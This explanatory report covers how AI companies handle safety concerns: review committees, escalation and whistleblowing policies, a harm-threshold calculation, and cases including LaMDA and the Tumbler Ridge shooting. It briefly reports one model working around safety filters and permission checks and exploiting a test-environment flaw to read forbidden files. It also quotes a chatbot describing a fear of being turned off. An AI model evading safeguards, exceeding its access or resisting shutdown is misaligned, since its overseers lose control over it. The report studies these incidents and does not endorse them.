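# Who decides when an AI system is a safety concern: ethics reviewers, engineers and executives inside AI companies

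## The people and committees involved

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide before each release whether the new system is safe enough for other people to use. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced systems to document how they assess the gravest risks, but the company still makes the first judgement about a particular system. Engineers train the system, testers try to make it misbehave, other staff compare it with the company's ethical principles, and an executive decides whether to release it. These people can disagree about whether the system is dangerous, and the executive who makes the final decision has seldom spent the most time with it.

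### Who does what

The builders are the engineers and researchers who design, train, test and maintain an AI system, including those who now direct AI tools that write the code. Product managers decide what the system is for, who will use it and when it should launch. Safety evaluators from inside and outside the company test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Ethics staff, whom many companies call the responsible-AI team, assess whether the product treats people fairly and respects their privacy and rights. Lawyers and compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own published commitments. Executives run all these departments and approve or refuse releases, and the board of directors oversees the executives.

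Risk managers in other industries sort staff into three "lines of defence", and Schuett (2022) adapted this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The first line makes the product and manages its risks, so it includes builders, product managers and the executives above them. The second line helps the first manage those risks but also monitors and challenges it, which is roughly the job of ethics, safety, legal and compliance staff. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

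The scheme became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said that their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies did have internal auditors. Schuett also found no good study of whether it reduces risk in any industry. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) still argued that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need the third line. Schuett conceded that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that isn't working.

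The European Union has since included similar roles in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules apply only to the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, and the drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. The text, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes an arrangement that satisfies the Code. A board committee oversees risk management, and the head of research or the head of product is responsible for managing the risk. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or product development. An audit function tells the board whether the whole process is adequate. The two executive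 jobs are kept separate because of an old concern in risk management that people responsible for a product's success will be too lenient about its dangers.

Actual companies fit the scheme loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rules of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, where a governance board oversees the most advanced models. The board's members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four come from what Schuett would call the second line, and none runs research or product. The assessment still gave G42 only 25% for whether it had an executive risk officer, because its framework mentions related roles but not that one.

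### One model, from training to monitoring

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* shows most clearly how a single model passes through these people and committees. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and a system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

The builders first trained the model on text from the web, other datasets and material generated by earlier models. They then trained it to behave as an assistant with the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. They saved "snapshots" of the model during training and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. At this stage, few people other than the builders and evaluators can know a model first-hand. Early signs in training suggested that this model would be very capable, and for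 the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely. The review was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems.

The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff an early version on February 24, 2026. Many more people then saw it work, though most saw only how it performed on their own tasks. Evaluators tested it for specific dangers, and Anthropic gave access to outside groups, including government organisations. The testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems without human help.

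Anthropic's subject experts then wrote up their findings, collected comments from colleagues and passed the file to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determined how the model changed the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The officer depends heavily on this file, and Anthropic acknowledges its weaknesses. The model had reached the top of many of the tests with objective scores, so the experts had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of staff who had used it. Late in the process, they also discovered oversights that had put them at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

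Anthropic then released the model only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, so that they could use it for defence. Its safety framework had not required this restriction, and Anthropic notes that it made the decision outside the framework.

The roles of ethics staff and product teams are clearer at Google. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), experts review AI launches against the company's AI Principles, with separate reviews for new models and for the many applications that product teams build on them. Someone reviewing an application looks at a particular use, such as an assistant in a web browser, and may know little about why the underlying model behaves as it does. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, legal and compliance staff conduct reviews to ensure that the people managing risk follow the framework, so they examine the process more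 than the model. Directors are furthest from the testing of models. A committee of OpenAI's board, for example, receives material changes to the framework.

The first person to notice a safety problem may work inside the company or outside it, and the search for problems continues after release. OpenAI expects to learn of safety incidents from automated monitoring, users, regulators, the press and its own employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two later configurations of its model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Most of the evaluations before release took place in-house. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, an incident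 that Anthropic rated as low in severity.

### Two traditions of review

Ethics staff and safety evaluators have different origins. Corporate AI ethics took shape from about 2017, during the "techlash", the public reaction against technology companies after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a brief based on interviews with 25 practitioners, attributes much of the field's growth to that pressure. Companies responded with statements of principle. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) lists early ones from Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, alongside the 23 Asilomar principles from a 2017 conference. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a rise in prominent documents of this kind from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual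 Report* (2021), which also includes documents from governments and other bodies, counts 117 between 2015 and 2020. Privacy, accountability and transparency were common themes. Critics complained that the principles were vague and mostly non-binding.

Companies set up ethics committees, standing groups that review projects or advise on them. How much power such a committee has is often unclear, even in written descriptions. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) defines it as a body that approves and monitors AI projects, but then describes it as giving "feedback and guidance" to the project team, which is a much weaker role. IBM created its AI Ethics Board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI, as quoted in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

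The second tradition dates from 2023 and grew from the fear that a very capable model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or might escape its operators' control. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a policy for such risks that year, and a developer piloted the first one in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published one by the end of the year. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists the same idea, which it calls "responsible capability scaling", first among nine practices for developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts more than a dozen companies that have since published a safety framework. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published set of rules for testing dangerous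 capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. Unlike the older documents, which state values, it sets thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Many companies now run both ethics and safety reviews. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the most capable models and leaves other risks to the company's wider responsibility practices, under its AI Principles. This split affects where people report concerns. An engineer who finds that a model marks down job applicants with foreign names would naturally go to the ethics team, while one who finds that it explains how to make a nerve agent would go to the safety evaluators. It may be unclear who should handle a concern that fits neither description.

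### Five terms and an invented case

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant to advise parents on children's medicines. A week before launch, an engineer notices that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the assistant sometimes reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the correct dose.

The company has already held an *ethics review*, in which people outside the team that builds a product or project assess it against the company's written principles. Two members of the responsible-AI team checked the assistant against a principle about protecting users' health. They read two hundred sample conversations that the builders had chosen. Every weight in the sample was in kilograms, and the reviewers found nothing wrong.

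The head of product holds the *decision right*, the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop a project. The reviewers can advise her to wait, but if she disagrees, the assistant launches. Real disputes can depend on whether reviewers decide or only advise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, which would make the group's advice binding.

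*Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority inside the company, as when the engineer tells his manager about the doses and the manager tells the head of product. It can happen in an informal conversation. A *formal channel* is a defined route for raising a concern, with a named recipient and a set procedure for handling it. In this company, it is a form that goes to the chief compliance officer, who must record every report and reply within ten days.

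In *whistleblowing*, an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. If the engineer fills in the form, he is both blowing the whistle internally and escalating through a formal channel. If the company launches anyway and he writes to the medicines regulator, he is blowing the whistle externally. Outsiders have few other ways to learn of such problems, which is one reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower protections among the main ways to make AI developers more transparent.

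In this case, a child could get the wrong dose even if nobody involved means any harm. The engineer knows the fault because he built the system, but his employer pays him to ship it, and the fault turned up a week before the deadline. The reviewers have less at stake in the launch date, but they saw only what the builders chose to show them. The head of product can stop the launch if someone tells her in time and in terms she takes seriously.

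Critics of the three-lines scheme have described the same weaknesses in banks. Schuett reports their complaints that first-line staff had incentives to put profit before risk, and that second-line staff often lacked the expertise to challenge them. The critics also doubted the second line's detachment, since it worked closely enough with the profit-seekers to pick up their attitudes. Evidence from banks may not carry over to AI companies. But the Stanford HAI researchers interviewed practitioners at technology companies, where ethics staff also had to rely on persuading engineers and product managers, and products often went out despite their concerns. This raises the questions of who should decide whether the assistant launches, and whether the engineer should be able to reach that person without going through colleagues who want it out on time.

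## What counts as a safety concern

The engineer's complaint about the wrong doses is easy to classify as a safety concern, because the assistant could hurt a child and nobody has fixed it. Other complaints about the same product are harder to classify. The label matters because a company may investigate one kind of complaint and only discuss another.

A *safety concern* is a good-faith belief, stated to someone able to act on it, that an AI system could cause harm that nobody is adequately dealing with. The belief must be honest, but it doesn't have to be correct. If an engineer reported that an assistant failed to convert pounds to kilograms, and it turned out to do so on a later screen, he would still have raised a safety concern.

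### Other complaints about the same product

Suppose three of the engineer's colleagues also object to the launch. One found that a builder deliberately removed every conversation with a weight in pounds from the sample that went to the ethics reviewers. She is reporting misconduct. Her complaint is about what the builder did, so it would stand even if the assistant never gave a wrong dose. An investigator can settle it by reading the logs and interviewing the builder.

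Another colleague thinks that no company should offer parents a chatbot when their child is ill and they ought to be talking to a pharmacist. This is a moral objection to the project, and it would stand even if the chatbot always gave the correct dose. But such objections often include a prediction. If he also expects parents to stop calling doctors, the company can test that, and this part of his complaint is a safety concern.

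The third colleague and the head of product have both read the engineer's report. The head of product decides to launch on time, with a notice asking parents to enter weights in kilograms. The colleague would have waited. They know the same facts but judged them differently, so her disagreement is about the decision.

In practice it is hard to tell this disagreement from a safety concern, because the distinction depends on how people interpret the word "adequately". The head of product believes the notice deals with the problem, but the engineer, who has watched parents ignore notices, disagrees. If the head of product's view prevails, the engineer's remaining complaint becomes a mere difference of opinion.

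### Two companies' definitions

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised and published in January 2026, separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct is behaviour that breaks the law or company policy or endangers people in the workplace, such as fraud, harassment or leaks to the media. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology might harm its customers, "third parties or society", even if nobody has broken a rule. The examples include biased outputs, features that enable fraud, new model capabilities and gaps in testing, so the category covers the subjects of both ethics review and the newer safety frameworks.

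Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns overlap when someone breaks a safety rule. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an AI Safety Concern. If a team skips a required test, the right category may depend on whether the team did so intentionally, and the employee who noticed will often not know that.

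When an employee escalates an AI Safety Concern, compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI specifies that this is not a formal investigation of the kind that can follow a report of misconduct, in which someone gathers documents, interviews those involved and determines whether anyone broke a rule. The staff may send the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that it raises "a business or policy decision" and that the appropriate people are already involved. In the invented case, compliance staff could close the file without anyone testing another dose if they established that the head of product had read the engineer's report and consulted the reviewers.

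Whoever sorts complaints has some power over their outcome. An employee who wants an investigation has a reason to present a safety problem as a colleague's wrongdoing, which is likely to make the colleague defensive.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating the categories differently. An investigator can check an expense claim against the expense rules, but there may be no rule for deciding whether a new model is too risky, and well-informed people disagree about it. OpenAI asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision-makers had good intentions, reasoned soundly and held a meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, but most of this test concerns how the decision was made, and a good process can still lead to a dangerous release.

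Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is much narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, notes that the document is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies that it had not made public. Besides an anonymous channel for possible RSP breaches, Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An Anthropic engineer who found a fault in children's doses could post it in the forum, but would probably have no breach to report, because the RSP deals with catastrophic risks.

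Under a narrow definition, whether a breach has occurred is closer to a question of fact, but only while the framework contains firm promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original RSP committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. An employee who saw training continue without those safeguards could have pointed to a broken promise. Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge to pause in favour of more flexible responses. Whether the same conduct breaches the policy might now be a matter of judgement. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8, so an employee also has to check which version was in force.

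Some of the most important decisions may fall outside such a definition. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, for example, was made outside its framework. An employee who thought that even the partners should not have the model would have had a serious safety concern but quite possibly no RSP breach to report.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice. The policy does accept far more kinds of complaint than Anthropic's, but an employee who raises a safety concern gets a review of how the company is making the decision, with no promise that anyone will investigate the danger itself.

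### How likely the harm has to be

Neither definition specifies how probable the harm must be before the company should act. A simple calculation gives that threshold and explains how two honest people can disagree about the same test results.

Suppose a company can release a system now or delay it for more testing, which will reveal any serious fault in time to fix it. If the system is harmless, delaying it causes a needless loss *D*, which includes lost revenue and whatever users miss by waiting. If the system is harmful, releasing it now causes a loss *H*. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful.

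Delay is wasted only when the system is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. The expected cost of releasing now is *p* × *H*. Delay is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Adding *p* × *D* to both sides gives *p* × (*D* + *H*) > *D*, and therefore

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a harmful release does 99, a delay is justified when the chance of a harmful release is above 1%. Someone who is 98% sure that the system is fine should still ask for the delay, because that leaves a 2% chance of harm.

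A manager who gives the harm only a tenth of that weight has an *H* of 9.9 and a threshold of 1/10.9, or about 9%. Suppose she and an engineer who counts the harm in full both estimate a 5% chance that the system is harmful, and neither has misread the evidence or lied about it. The engineer wants to wait because he calculates an expected loss of 4.95 from releasing the system and 0.95 from delaying it. The manager agrees on the figure for delay but puts the expected loss from release at 0.495, so she wants to launch.

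The manager may discount the harm because it would fall on strangers, while the delay would hurt her own team. A more respectable reason would be that she expects a competitor to release a similar system anyway and thinks waiting would prevent only a tenth of the harm, which leads to the same threshold. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive made a related argument about the pledge to pause, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Colleagues can't easily tell whether a manager believes this only because it is convenient.

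It is optimistic to assume that testing will find the fault. If testing would find it only half the time, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%, because the chance that the delay actually prevents the harm must exceed 1%. The inputs are also guesses, especially for a kind of accident that has never happened. The calculation is still useful for finding out what a dispute is about. Another experiment might resolve a disagreement over *p*. If people disagree about how much the harm matters, the company has to decide whose weighting to use, because no experiment can settle that.

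It is wrong to require an engineer to prove that a system is dangerous before the company will delay it. Delaying only when the chance of harm is above 50% would make sense if a needless delay were as bad as the harm itself, but a poisoned child is plainly worse than a few lost days of sales.

### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer who worked on AI ethics at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that researchers in Google's Responsible AI group were testing chatbots built on LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic behaviour, and that this work persuaded Lemoine that the model was a person. *Google AI Engineer on Leave After Claiming Chatbot is Sentient*, an article in AI Business, reports that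 he had set out his belief in a document for Google executives in April.

Lemoine's evidence consisted largely of conversations. In an exchange that The Conversation reprinted, he asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, and its reply described "a very deep fear of being turned off". Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns under its AI Principles and told him that the evidence did not support them, according to ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient*.

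Google's best argument was that LaMDA tended to follow leading questions. A model trained on human writing will produce something about death when a user asks about its fears, whether or not it has any, so the transcripts could not show whether LaMDA had feelings. Google's other arguments were weaker. According to Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*, the company said it knew of nobody else making such claims, although hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA. But they had seen the same kind of ambiguous text. Google also said that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews, according to Fortune (2022). Those reviews are relevant here only if the reviewers considered whether the model had feelings, not just whether it might insult or mislead people.

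Lemoine feared harm to LaMDA, so his claim was not really about safety in the sense of harm that an AI system might cause. OpenAI's later definition would not clearly cover it either, because LaMDA could count as one of the "third parties" only if Lemoine was right that it had feelings. The claim is closer to a moral objection that depends on a disputed fact: if LaMDA had feelings, Google would owe it some consideration. The philosophers writing in The Conversation saw nothing in principle to prevent a machine from having moral status. To take that possibility seriously, a company would need people who study minds, and evidence other than a chatbot's description of itself.

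Another of his complaints fits the definition easily. Fortune reported his view that the data behind the technology lacked contributions from many cultures, and that this would bias the AI towards "rich, white Western values". The complaint was close to his assigned work, and Google could have tested it by comparing the answers LaMDA gave to people of different backgrounds.

Google put Lemoine on leave in early June and had dismissed him by the end of July. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the company's reason for the leave was that he had broken confidentiality by hiring a lawyer for LaMDA and speaking to a member of a congressional committee. Lemoine disputed the part about the lawyer. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lodewick (2022) reported his explanation that he had only introduced the chatbot to a lawyer, at its request. Google rejected his claim about LaMDA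 for lack of evidence, and separately treated the way he pursued it as misconduct.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the town's secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

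In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether to ban the user and whether to alert the police. The Wall Street Journal first reported what happened next. The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, describes a discussion among about a dozen employees. According to The Standard, some of them took the conversations as a sign of real violence to come.

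It is still unclear who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026), drawing on the same Journal report, attributes it to the group of staff who had debated it. People who were at the school gave a third version in 30 lawsuits filed on September 2. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman approved the decision. They make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand.

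Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. According to Claims Journal (2026), the complaints also accuse the company of ignoring the risk of deaths or accepting it to protect its brand. Kwon denied that the people making these decisions fail to put safety first. But in the remarks that Bond and Claims Journal quote, he did not say who had decided against calling the police.

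OpenAI said it refers a user to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in this account. Planning is a narrower test than risk, since a person can pose a risk without typing out a plan.

The formula applies here too, if *D* is the harm from a needless call to the police and *H* the harm from failing to report a real attacker. A needless call exposes private conversations and may send officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. With the earlier values, OpenAI should call once the probability that a user is a real attacker reaches 1%. Of the users exactly at that threshold, 99 in 100 would be harmless, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. A company could therefore want a stricter test and still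 care about preventing murder. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, asks whether OpenAI's policies took account of the risk of not reporting or only of reporting too much. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. O'Leary mentions both privacy and threats to life but doesn't say how the company weighs them against each other.

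The word "imminent" adds a condition that the formula lacks. Waiting for signs that an attack is close makes sense if the company can keep watching the user. OpenAI gave up its best way of monitoring the user when it closed her account. She opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. So, at least according to the company, the same conversations would lead to a different decision because the criteria changed. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks on the thresholds in the automated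 system. Altman apologised to the town in April.

In her letter of February 26, O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" earlier, which suggests that it began before the shooting. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it asked the company when the new criteria took effect and got no answer. If they were in place before February 10, applying them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned might have caught the shooter's, but O'Leary did not mention any such review.

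The employees who wanted to call the police were worried more about a user than about a fault in the model, although the plaintiffs' lawyer says the chatbot was helping to plan murders. Their worry would qualify as an AI Safety Concern under OpenAI's current policy, which covers misuse. But compliance staff could have called it a policy decision that the appropriate people were already making. About a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, and they had a threshold to apply. Reviewers checking whether the right people had discussed the matter properly could have approved a decision that OpenAI would now reverse.

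OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how reviewers pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation, but does not identify who makes the final decision to call the police. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who make money from them, and that governments should have created an independent authority.

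Courts may yet establish more. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November, it asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chats sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

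A California judge has ordered the release of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders will then be able to judge how strong the warning signs were, but they will know that an attack followed, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to estimate the chance of one.

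## Review against written principles

The OpenAI staff who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account had a test for that kind of decision. Ethics reviewers usually have to start from a much broader principle, such as a promise to avoid unfair bias, and work out what it requires of a particular product. Google and Microsoft have both described how their reviewers do this.

### Google

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) lists seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. It also lists four things Google would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose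 contravenes international law and human rights.

Six months after publishing the principles, Google described them as "intentionally high-level", so they had to be interpreted case by case. The company divided this work among three groups. A responsible innovation team of social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and others, some of them part-time, made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. The third group, a council of senior executives, ranked above the other two.

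Google's undated summary *The AI Principles Review Process* describes a review in four steps. At intake, the reviewers identify which principles a project touches. Any team can ask for a review, and the reviewers also look at new research papers and product ideas. They then analyse the possible benefits and harms, compare the project with earlier cases and consult specialists in subjects such as privacy or security. Next, they decide whether Google should pursue the project. Finally, they recommend tests and changes, such as checking a model for bias.

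In its 2022 update, Google defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers consider how large the risk would be without safeguards and match the safeguards to it. They also count the harm of not launching, since holding back a tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease could leave patients worse off. As with the earlier calculation about delaying a release, the result depends on how much weight someone gives each harm.

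On paper, the reviewers could decide on all but the broadest projects. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, also from 2022, lists three possible results of a review: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Most projects could launch if the team accepted the reviewers' suggestions. A new application that might affect several product areas went to the executives who led the research, product and business departments. They sat as the Advanced Technology Review Council and made the final decision.

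Google sometimes turned down business. In 2020, a financial firm wanted Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google Cloud thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews. A committee known internally as Lemonaid, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, reviewed potential deals. It voted unanimously against this one because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. It also ruled out all other deals involving creditworthiness until the company could resolve the problem.

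A second Cloud committee, Iced Tea, was reviewing a service, on sale since 2015, that sorted photographs of people by emotion. The executive council had already held back new emotion-reading services, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings.

Google first stopped Imagen, a model that generates images from text, from depicting people, even in internal tests. Staff who tried it were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to test whether existing software could recognise and block photorealistic ones. It could, so Google allowed pictures of people that were not photorealistic. Google still kept the model from the public in 2022, in part because Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes.

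A year later, Google weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefits of realistic images of people for small businesses and creators, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). It decided to make the technology available with testing and filters. Its principles had not changed. Better safeguards may explain the different decision, but so may competition, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

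Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, VentureBeat reported, and more than 500 in 2023 alone, when it reviewed every generative AI project. In 2022, Google also referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless it was counting differently. Over the same period, Google made ethics review part of ordinary corporate compliance. It moved the responsible innovation team into its compliance office in 2022, and the next year it was merging AI reviews into its general system for managing business risk. Making reviews part of the normal launch process probably makes them harder for product teams to skip, but it may also make it harder for reviewers to raise questions that aren't on the form.

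On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the old principles with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It dropped the list of things it would not build. Fortune (2025) reported that when a reporter asked about the pledges on weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention them. In that post, Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in the technology. They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies now offered common rules.

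Google has kept parts of the old list. It still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. SiliconANGLE (2025) also quotes a commitment to "appropriate human oversight". Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter published by his office that the announcement's language was vague.

The revision makes a reviewer's job harder. Under the old principles, she could reject a proposal because it was for a weapon. Now she has to show that the weapon's harms outweigh its benefits, perhaps over the objections of a sales team with a large contract and a general who believes the weapon will save lives.

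Google still reviews its launches, and its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes requirements that depend on the product. For example, an application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to identify its output as AI-made. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then examine the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. In 2026, Google named the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, as the body that approves new models. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. The Advanced Technology Review Council is not on the company's 2026 list of governance forums, and it is unclear whether it still meets.

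The company publishes an annual report and "model cards" that describe particular models. The reports include selected cases, which give a good idea of what a review involves but not of how often reviewers refuse a project.

### Microsoft

Microsoft set up an advisory committee on AI ethics in 2017, called Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research). The company later created an Office of Responsible AI to write rules and run reviews.

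Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, says staff must notify the office of any "sensitive use". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives three criteria. A project needs review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that sets priorities for health care would meet the first criterion, and cameras in public places could meet the third because they might discourage people from protesting. The invented assistant for children's medicines would meet the second because a wrong dose could injure a child.

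The criteria cover misuse, so a builder can't avoid review by pointing to a product's innocent purpose. But someone on the team has to foresee the misuse and report it.

The best-documented case concerns Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft software that imitates a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, or let someone fake a politician's words. A panel of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. As Euronews reported, the panel approved a full release in February 2021 on the conditions that Microsoft verify the speaker's consent and that staff trained in its policies approve purchases. The panel could evidently delay a product and restrict its use. It is less clear whether the panel or Smith would have prevailed had they disagreed.

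The number of cases has since grown quickly. Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, and almost a quarter of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved products built for particular customers.

During the same twelve months, Microsoft also conducted nearly 2,500 broader reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. To cope with this volume, it has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects the requirements that apply. Non-experts can use this system, but its results depend on their answers, so an engineer who hasn't noticed a fault can answer honestly and still give the reviewers no reason to look for it. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make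 sure products get the right level of scrutiny.

Some of these reviews cover other companies' work. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and it reviewed every flagship model it added there, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

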